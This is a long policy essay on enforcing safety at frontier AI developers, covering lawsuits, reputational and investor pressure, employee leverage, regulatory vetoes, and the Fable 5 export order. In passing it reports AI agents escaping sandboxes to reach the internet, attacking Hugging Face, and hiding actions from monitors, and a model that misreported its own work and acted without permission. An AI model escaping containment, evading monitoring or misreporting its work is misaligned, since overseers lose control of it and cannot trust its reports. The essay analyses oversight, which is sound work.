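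The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome has become public. Without the full record, it is hard to say who was right. But OpenAI wrote the promise, interpreted it when the model came out and chose the tests that interpretation relied on. A prosecutor would have to overcome all of this to win at most $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty for a vaguely worded promise is probably very low. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A legislature could apply the same rule to safety frameworks, which would give developers a reason to write clearly.

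### Lawsuits under older laws

California's main action so far relies on older laws. Its November suit over the Hugging Face attack brings one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times that amount, but the total in this suit depends on how the court counts violations. If the court counted 80 losses of control, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered, the total would be $88 million. Both figures are illustrations, and no court has ruled on the claims.

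The other remedies may matter more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would reduce the gain from a breach, though the profit from a badly run test may be hard to measure. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices. SB 53 allows such orders only to protect whistleblowers, which is probably one reason the attorney general turned to older laws.

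The nuisance claim also goes further than SB 53 in substance. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A judge who accepted this would be deciding that a developer took too much risk, regardless of what its documents promised. Governor Newsom's 2024 veto kept that judgement out of the state's AI law, but a court may still make it under nuisance law, which is much older.

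Private groups are trying a similar approach. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same Unfair Competition Law, seeking an injunction. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement about insurance and its chief executive's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". If courts treat such candour as evidence against a company, its lawyers will advise it to say less, and a stronger threat of penalties would then make its explanations worse. Legislators could reduce this conflict by protecting honest risk estimates from use in court while still penalizing false ones.

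More cases may follow. Attorney General Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating several AI laboratories. Reuters' *California attorney general issues investigative subpoena to OpenAI* calls this the first official US enforcement action on rogue AI agents.

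### The European Commission's requests

The Commission's only known enforcement under the AI Act has been requests for information. It began sending these in August and later sent others to OpenAI and Anthropic. No fine is publicly known, but three months is too short to conclude much from that.

The requests could still be effective, because the deterrence condition is easy to meet. A regulator knows immediately whether a company has replied, so the chance of detecting silence is close to 100%, and refusing gains the company little unless it has something serious to hide.

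A partial answer is harder to detect, and it can fall far short of what an investigator wants. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If the Commission judged an answer like the one California describes to be incomplete, it could fine the company without suing it first.

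## Pressure from reputation, investors and employees

A $1 million fine could still deter a developer if news of the breach also drove away investors, customers or staff. These groups can act without a statute or a court. If they reacted strongly enough, a disclosure law could work without large penalties, because publishing the facts would itself deter recklessness. Their reaction depends on what each group can withhold, what it has to know first, and whether its own interests favour caution.

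| Group | What it can withhold | What it has to know | Where its own interest points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Money for computing and staff | Whether a danger will cost the company money | Towards caution about losses the company would bear, otherwise towards speed |
| Customers | Revenue | Whether the model will fail them or damage their systems | Towards reliability, but also towards more capable models |
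| Employees | Labour and expertise | What the company is building and how its tests went | Both ways, since they share the danger but may own shares and want to keep their jobs |

### Reputation after fraud and after pollution

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a scandal costs a company. These studies measure how far the company's share price moves when the news comes out, beyond what movements in the wider market would explain.

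*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that US authorities had pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when the misconduct came to light. About a quarter of that loss brought the share price down to what it would have been with honest accounts. Expected fines and lawsuits made up another 9% of the loss. The researchers attributed the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation, because investors expected customers to buy less and lenders and suppliers to demand better terms.

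Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, including $0.36 in legal penalties. The researchers calculated the reputational loss by subtracting the other losses from the total, so it would include any cost they missed. They studied only companies that were caught, so the figures don't show how many others avoided misconduct for fear of such a loss.

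*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found, by contrast, that companies that broke environmental laws lost only about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them. A summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova reports that the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and that share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when a newspaper first reported an allegation. For the 148 cases with data on fines, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, more than the average loss to shareholders. When the researchers left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation made up about a fifth of the loss, but they could not distinguish that share from zero.

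The sample ended before social media and before many investors followed environmental ratings, so the reputational penalty for pollution might be larger now. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study on more recent data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share prices fell less than in the earlier study. Average legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value.

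The most likely reason for the difference is that fraud hurts the people who do business with a company, while pollution mostly hurts others. A bank that lent money on the strength of false accounts will charge more for the next loan or refuse it. Someone who buys paint from a company that poisoned a distant river still gets the same paint. The fraud cases support this explanation, because Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, the unwritten promises that business partners have to take on trust.

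An engineered pathogen would mostly kill people who had never dealt with the AI developer, so it resembles pollution more than harm to people a firm does business with. The pollution studies suggest that informal sanctions are a poor substitute for legal ones in such cases. Shareholders' losses after a violation were related to the size of the eventual fine, not to the type of harm or the cost of cleaning it up. If investors in AI developers behave the same way, a state's maximum fine of $1 million gives them very little reason to react.

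The fall in share prices after the first Toxics Release Inventory figures may have a similar explanation. Investors could have been estimating future fines and clean-up bills without caring about the pollution itself.

A developer that lies about its risks could face a loss closer to the fraud result. A reputational loss of two-thirds of 38% is about a quarter of a company's value, or $250 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. This figure is only illustrative, because even the largest tenth of listed companies in the fraud study were worth an average of $16.3 billion. The size of the loss could depend heavily on whether investors see a misleading safety report as a lie told to them or as a danger to other people.

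### Investors

Nobody can run this kind of event study on the July break-ins, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares at the time. A stock market listing would let investors respond to a developer's conduct each trading day by buying or selling its shares, and securities law would apply to what the developer tells them.

Candid listing documents could weaken that pressure, though. An investor who buys Anthropic's shares after reading the filing's long warnings about catastrophic risk can't easily claim that the company misled her about the general danger. She might still have a case if the company lied about a particular safeguard, such as a filter that failed its tests.

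Investors also have a lot of money that depends on fast growth. Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. That is about 32 times the company's revenue for the first half of the year, although many of the commitments are spread over years. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this capital "bets on speed" and will keep the companies from slowing down. They may overstate this pressure, because a company with such large bills is also vulnerable to a scandal that frightens its lenders. But a pause would immediately make the bills harder to pay, whereas a pandemic that the pause might prevent may never happen.

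The best reason to expect more from investors is that many of them have diversified holdings. A pension fund would lose heavily on its other investments in a catastrophe, so it might want an AI developer to be more careful than the developer's own profits justify. Suppose a fund has $100 billion, including $1 billion in a developer, and a risky release would raise the developer's value by 5%. The fund would gain $50 million. If a catastrophe would halve the value of its other $99 billion, the fund should object once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 10,000, its expected loss would be about $5 million, well below the $50 million gain.

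Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass death is far more than most people would accept for one product launch. The fund's accounts cover its investments but not deaths among its members. To weigh that risk, the fund would also need to know its probability, which the developer itself can barely estimate.

### Customers

Customers can be very effective enforcers when a fault affects them directly. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, gives the example of Wi-Fi equipment, which manufacturers submit to an industry-funded testing laboratory because nobody would buy a hotspot that works with only some devices. Buyers find the fault within minutes and bear the consequences themselves. Kun contrasts this with car inspections, which the law has to require, and concludes that neither market pressure nor law is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

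AI customers will notice some dangerous behaviour. A business that gives an agent access to its files wants to know that the agent will not delete them or lie about what it did. If an agent breaks out of its restrictions inside a customer's network, the victim does business with the developer, as in the fraud cases, and the developer's reputation could suffer badly. A weak biological filter, however, causes that customer no trouble.

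Even customers who care want two things that conflict. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being "lazy", or giving up when it meets an obstacle. Customers see laziness every day, but they may use a model for months before they notice it overstepping.

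### Employees

Employees know more about a developer's models than any other group, and they can also have power over its board, as OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

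The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave at once, and they had somewhere to go. They used this power to restore a chief executive, not to demand more caution. They probably did so partly out of loyalty to Altman and partly because the board had failed to explain its decision properly. Money mattered too, since many employees had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

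In 2026 a much smaller share of AI company staff pushed the other way by signing "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that she and 1,385 others had signed it, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier laboratories.

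Signing a petition takes nothing away from an employer, whereas in the 2023 letter almost the whole workforce threatened to leave. Asking the government to act was still sensible, because staff who forced their own company to slow down would not have slowed its rivals. Many who signed the petition presumably thought only a rule for every company would help.

Resigning is a bigger sacrifice for the employee but doesn't necessarily do more harm to the company. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His resignation attracted attention, but Anthropic also lost someone who could have objected from the inside, and his replacement may be less worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, stayed. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he said publicly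 that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Someone in his position can keep watching the tests but can't stop a release just by criticizing it.

The company can also punish its critics. OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company suspected them of passing details of its internal model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff had asked to see their personal phones and found that some of their messages were set to disappear.

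OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why it fired them. OpenAI says that they violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny breaking the rules and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that they had been raising concerns inside the company about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation.

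The dismissals could discourage other employees either way. Wang said she feared that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A developer has a legitimate reason to protect its designs, which are very valuable to rivals. But a model's design can determine whether anyone can monitor it, so the same information may be both a trade secret and a safety concern. Anthropic's agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has this problem. Under the agreement, METR's staff get access much like an employee's, but Anthropic tells its own employees not to share model architectures with them.

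A law could reduce the conflict by naming an office where any employee may report confidential designs, and by protecting everyone who uses it. Employees would then not have to choose between staying silent and using an unapproved channel.

Employees' leverage may also shrink. OpenAI gave way in 2023 because it could not develop models without its researchers. If AI systems take over more of that work, as Anthropic's figure of 26% suggests they are starting to, a threat to walk out will put less pressure on managers.

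### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in 2026 without any known legal order. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it meant to release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company announced this on 18 August, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

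The second pause, which lasted 11 days, followed the escape of 20 September, in which a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. The company says it repaired these flaws before training resumed on 1 October. If so, the pause made its research environments safer.

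These episodes are evidence that a leading developer can stop for at least a fortnight and survive. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop for as long as safety required, because OpenAI decided what to pause, which repairs were sufficient and when to start again. It announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, a delay twice as long as the pause itself.

Outsiders had limited information about the repairs. During a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*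 (2026). METR also said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing demanding tasks without human help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said the model did not meet OpenAI's standard for safety and alignment.

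OpenAI gave up a launch on the eve of its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. Such a sacrifice helps distinguish a working safety process from a formality, but several motives besides concern about catastrophe could explain the decision.

OpenAI might have withheld the model for commercial reasons, as a carmaker would delay a car with unreliable brakes. Most obviously, the model's faults would have annoyed customers. A business does not want to pay for an agent that misreports its own work or opens applications without permission.

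OpenAI also gave up relatively little by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Customers already had new models to buy. The company said it would now concentrate on making later and more capable models safer, so it did not abandon the research behind the cancelled release.

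Legal pressure is another plausible motive. California's attorney general had announced his investigation that month, and the spokesperson who commented on the shelved release also promised to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry rather than one company. No law required OpenAI to withhold the model, but a company that expects lawsuits and new legislation has good reason to look careful. Legal pressure would explain the September decisions better than the first pause, which OpenAI began before the California investigation became public.

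Self-protection is probably the simplest explanation for the pauses. The agents had broken into parts of OpenAI's own systems, where an intruder could do the company enormous damage, so it had to secure them whether or not it was concerned about the public. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said at a briefing that the August measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the attack. At the same briefing, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency to advance".

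Some of OpenAI's leaders and staff may have been worried as well as having these other motives. An overseer mainly needs to know whether OpenAI would still hold back if worry were its only motive. Suppose it is about to release a model that is honest and obedient, customers love it, and a rival will soon launch something similar. The model's only serious fault is that its filters fail to block one in 20 attempts to get help with a virus. Customers would not complain, and investors would see little legal cost. Some employees would object, but perhaps too few to stop the launch. OpenAI did not face these conditions during the pauses or when it shelved the release.

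## How a veto works and who answers for it

If a developer would release a popular model despite its weak virus filters, only someone else with the power to refuse can prevent the release. Whether that power works depends on what it covers, who has to prove what, how long the official who holds it has to decide, what happens if she does nothing, and who can overrule her.

### What a veto has to specify

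A veto can apply to training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it to customers or publishing its weights. A veto over release alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were running in OpenAI's internal tests. A veto over training comes early enough, but the official has no model to test yet, so she has to judge the developer's security, its plans and the amount of computing power it wants to use. The case for a veto is probably strongest when a company wants to publish weights, because no later order can undo that.

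When the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in AI, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's quick biology tests, for instance, could no longer show whether a model's risk was low or high. A developer would have to withhold such a model if it had to prove the model safe, but could release it if an official had to prove it dangerous.

Deadlines matter most when officials are short of staff. Suppose an office can review one model at a time, each review takes 20 days, and two companies file on the same day. The second review ends on day 40. If the office's silence counts as consent after 30 days, the second company can release its model ten days before the review ends. If silence counts as refusal, the company has to wait those ten days, and it would wait just as long if the delay came from slow work rather than a lack of staff.

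An appeal can go to the official's superior, a tribunal or a court, and the law has to specify whether the refusal stays in force during the appeal. If it does, and the appeal takes six months, a company could win its case after rivals had overtaken the model. If it doesn't, any company can temporarily suspend a refusal by appealing.

The common forms of veto settle these questions differently.

| Form | What it covers | Who has to make a case | If the official does nothing | Example |
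|---|---|---|---|---|
| License | A company's right to do a type of work | The company | The company can't start | Running a US nuclear plant |
| Product approval | One product | The company | The product stays off the market | A new medicine |
| Notice and waiting period | One planned action | The official, once the company has filed | The action goes ahead when the period ends | A first human trial of a new drug in the US |
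| Court order | Whatever the order names | The official, to a judge | The action goes ahead | Anthropic's draft bill |
| Stop order | An action under way | The official, sometimes only to herself | The action continues | The Fable 5 order, in practice |

A license suits dangers that come from how a company works, such as badly sealed test environments, because the official can withdraw it for poor conduct across many projects. But a licensed company may not need permission for each release. Under product approval, the official reviews each model but can miss what happens inside the company before the review.

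The waiting period is a compromise that legislators have discussed less for AI than the other forms. A US drug company may start a first human trial 30 days after sending its plans to the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. The agency doesn't need a judge's permission, and it can also halt a trial that has begun. For AI, a waiting period would guarantee officials time to review a model without letting an understaffed office block everything by default, but it would offer no protection if they didn't do the review.

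### Powers that officials held but did not use

Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank, collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. Its supervisor, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), knew about the bank's problems and could have withdrawn its license. In a report that December, FINMA said that between 2018 and 2022 it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risks. It had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that FINMA never used its strongest power.

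FINMA had good reason to hesitate, because closing a bank of that size could have set off the crisis it wanted to avoid. It also couldn't impose fines, a power it asked for afterwards. So it had many mild measures and one drastic one, with too little in between. An AI regulator could end up in the same position if its only serious power were to switch off a model that hospitals and banks rely on. It would be more likely to act if it could also freeze new sign-ups, disable one capability or hold back the next model.

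The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a regulator can give its veto to the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. US law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, and the FAA did so with the MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing changed the software so that it could move the tail about four times as far as the original safety assessment had assumed. Some FAA engineers learned of the change only after the first crash, which killed 189 people in October 2018.

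The FAA could still ground the aircraft. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second crash killed 157 people on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the European Union had done so.

Regulators delegate to the company because it has more engineers who understand the product, and the imbalance is at least as great in frontier AI. If an AI regulator approved models on the strength of tests that developers designed, ran and summarized, the developers would effectively hold the veto that the law gave the regulator. Officials could avoid this by running the few decisive tests themselves, such as the test of whether a model can help an amateur culture a virus, and by requiring a new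 review whenever the developer changes something the approval relied on.

### OpenAI's safety committee

Some vetoes exist inside companies. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards for a model or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This power is one of the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in October 2025.

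Under those terms, the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see its information. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. These arrangements are an improvement on a committee that the chief executive could dissolve. But when the terms took effect, every other director of the foundation also sat on the company's board, so most of the people who could halt a release were also responsible for the business seeking that release.

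The committee can stop a release, but the published terms don't require a release to wait for its consent. Outsiders can't tell whether it has ever used this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays until the company met certain conditions, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop power that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". The committee could publish a yearly count of the releases it had delayed or changed without revealing anything about the models.

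OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 how hard it is to use legal authority when most of the staff object. A committee that halted a major launch could face similar resistance. It would probably last longer if it could explain its reasons publicly and an outside official could back it.

### An outside supervisor with a stop power

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose putting the stop in the hands of someone who doesn't work for the company. In October 2026, by their account, no laboratory had yet said who outside it could stop anything. They would place an independent team inside each frontier laboratory, with an employee's access and the authority to halt three kinds of action:

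- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment.

An independent body would pay the teams from a common fund that all the laboratories pay into. A concern would go first to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person who holds the veto would not report to the chief executive, so the laboratory could not dismiss her. The design is partly modelled on bank supervision, where officials use their minor powers constantly and their strongest one very rarely.

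Under the proposal, each laboratory would also publish two times for every new generation of models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents the team fixed in advance. Suppose one generation takes 150 days to build and 60 to check, and the next takes 90 to build and 100 to check. The company could start training a third generation before anyone had finished reviewing the second. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished work "review debt". They don't treat equal times as a danger line, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. Instead, each laboratory would state beforehand what reviewers must complete before it takes the next step.

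This would have been useful at OpenAI, where engineers needed about two months to understand the traffic they saw in May. But a company can shorten its checking time by making the review easier, and lengthen its building time by starting to count early. Under the proposal, the supervisor therefore measures both times and keeps the raw records.

For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask laboratories only to publish things: who holds each power, how they made their decisions, and the two times. None of this gives an outsider a veto. The stop power would come later, through a contract that takes effect once a set number of laboratories have signed. A laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work elsewhere, which is why they expect that a law will eventually be necessary. They also accept that the supervisors would depend on the laboratory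 for access and expertise, that many would have worked for one, and that a person can't stop a system that acts faster than she can respond. (Three of the four researchers work on tools for this kind of decision review, as they disclose.)

Even so, the contract could be worth trying before a law exists, because it would show how often a supervisor with full access wants to stop something. The difficulty would be getting laboratories to sign it. Those that say they cannot slow down alone would be giving an outsider the power to slow them down, and any of them could keep the contract from taking effect by waiting for the others to sign first.

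### The order against Fable 5

The US government stopped a frontier model in June 2026 without a law written for the purpose. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners in cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, found prompts that got Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about the finding. A letter from the Commerce Department reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June.

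The two sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to act before they sent the letter, but disagree about what the officials asked for and how the company responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". An unnamed senior official says in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company did not take the request seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that officials gave no details on the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

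They also disagree about how dangerous the bypass was. Sacks said that it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the bypass exposed some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. The company reports that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. This is fairly strong evidence that the bypass added little to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic chose which models to test, and the government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders can't rule out that officials knew of something worse.

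The legal basis was also disputed. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that such letters usually concern sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific customers, and that a ban covering every foreign national was unprecedented. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, but the letter applied to foreigners everywhere and didn't specify which of those uses the models enabled.

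Using a model over the internet probably doesn't count as an export. Export rules cover the "release" of technology, and a user who types a question never sees the model's weights or code. The department could reply that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. But the rules don't treat ordinary software as released merely because someone could laboriously reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the authority plausible, partly because a model's answers might be controlled information. But he also noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that they don't already apply.

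Access returned through negotiation. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. By the company's own figures, Anthropic's new filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. When the department lifted the controls on 30 June, it said in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved US organisations.

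The government therefore obtained commitments about future models that no statute required. It also gained leverage over other companies. A June executive order had set up a voluntary system in which developers may show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't participate (S&P Global, 2026). Participation is still legally voluntary, but a developer that declined would take a considerable risk.

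The order worked as a veto but had almost none of the features that let anyone contest one. It lacked a published standard and an expiry date. Once it was in force, the models stayed off as long as officials said nothing, so Anthropic had to satisfy them without having been told in writing what would be enough.

### Holding the holder to account

An official with a stop power should have to explain herself to a forum, just as a developer should. Kessler said an "is informed" letter doesn't need approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, so the Commerce Department did not have to persuade any other agency first.

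On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capability, what would persuade it to restore access, and who would decide. Kessler answered some questions at a hearing in July. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, and he declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. The hearing provided some answerability, but it came too late to affect the order because the controls had already ended.

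Courts were even less useful, because section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from the usual form of judicial review, as well as from the usual duty to consult the public. Some other legal claims remain possible. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had, and the exemption supports that description. Under an earlier version of the export statute, however, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, considered ordinary court review of the department's export decisions entirely appropriate, provided that judges took care not to burden foreign policy and national security.

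One customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, did sue, asking a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. In a similar dispute over arms-export licenses in 2007, the State Department ended its policy of refusing one applicant before the applicant's appeal was decided. The D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court, then dismissed the appeal as moot and cancelled the lower court's judgment. An official can thus impose a stop order for a few weeks, extract concessions and lift it without having to defend it in court.

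The Atlantic Council proposes that, before suspending a widely used model, the government should have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, send it to congressional committees within 48 hours, and let the company appeal. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. War on the Rocks also calls for written findings, strict time limits and judicial review. It argues that Congress should create both a body to evaluate models and a legal power to act on its findings, because either would work poorly without the other.

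The written finding would have made the most difference to Fable 5. The 30-day limit would have made none, because the government lifted the order after 18 days. Requiring *ongoing* harm would be a serious mistake for catastrophic risk. An official who learned that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would have to wait until someone was using the model to make one. A finding of likely catastrophic harm, with the evidence attached, would be a better standard.

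An agency can act quickly and still give reasons. The Food and Drug Administration can put a drug trial on hold by telephone, but it must briefly explain why and must send a written explanation within 30 days. For AI, the deadline could be two or three days, and a judge could read classified evidence in private. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have known over the weekend what it had to fix.

All these checks apply when an official stops something, so they would not have helped with FINMA and the FAA, which failed by not acting. A decision to allow a release is hard to appeal, because the people it endangers don't know about it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act and that someone else review them. For the Monday release, the official would write down on Friday which tests she had read, which warnings she had received and why she did not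 object. A legislative committee or an inspector could question her about that record while the company could still switch the model off. But to protect herself, she might start refusing releases too readily, and mistaken refusals also do harm.

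## What wrong approvals and wrong refusals cost

An official who can veto a product can err by approving one she should have stopped or by refusing one she should have allowed. A needless delay is a milder form of wrong refusal. Statisticians call it a Type I error when a regulator approves a drug that doesn't work, and a Type II error when the regulator rejects one that works. An official can avoid every wrong approval by refusing everything, so the absence of disasters doesn't show that she is doing her job well.

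### Which mistake gets the blame

Newspapers can name some of the people killed by an approved drug and ask why the regulator let it through, but people who die while a regulator holds up a good drug rarely know that it would have saved them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary by a longtime critic of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard" and argues that their invisibility gives the agency a reason to delay. People who are denied a drug can sometimes draw public attention, as AIDS activists did by protesting outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, but only if they know that the drug might help them.

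With frontier AI, officials may well be blamed more for wrong refusals than for wrong approvals. A developer whose model is refused is rich, knows what the refusal cost and can complain to Congress the same day. A wrong approval would usually go unnoticed. If each release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, an official could approve 20 and there would still be a 98% chance that none of them would contribute to one (0.999^20 ≈ 0.98). Officials would be under pressure to approve too many models until the first disaster or near miss, and perhaps to refuse too many afterwards.

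### When waiting pays

A simple rule weighs the two mistakes against each other. Delaying a release is worthwhile when

Δp × L > c × t

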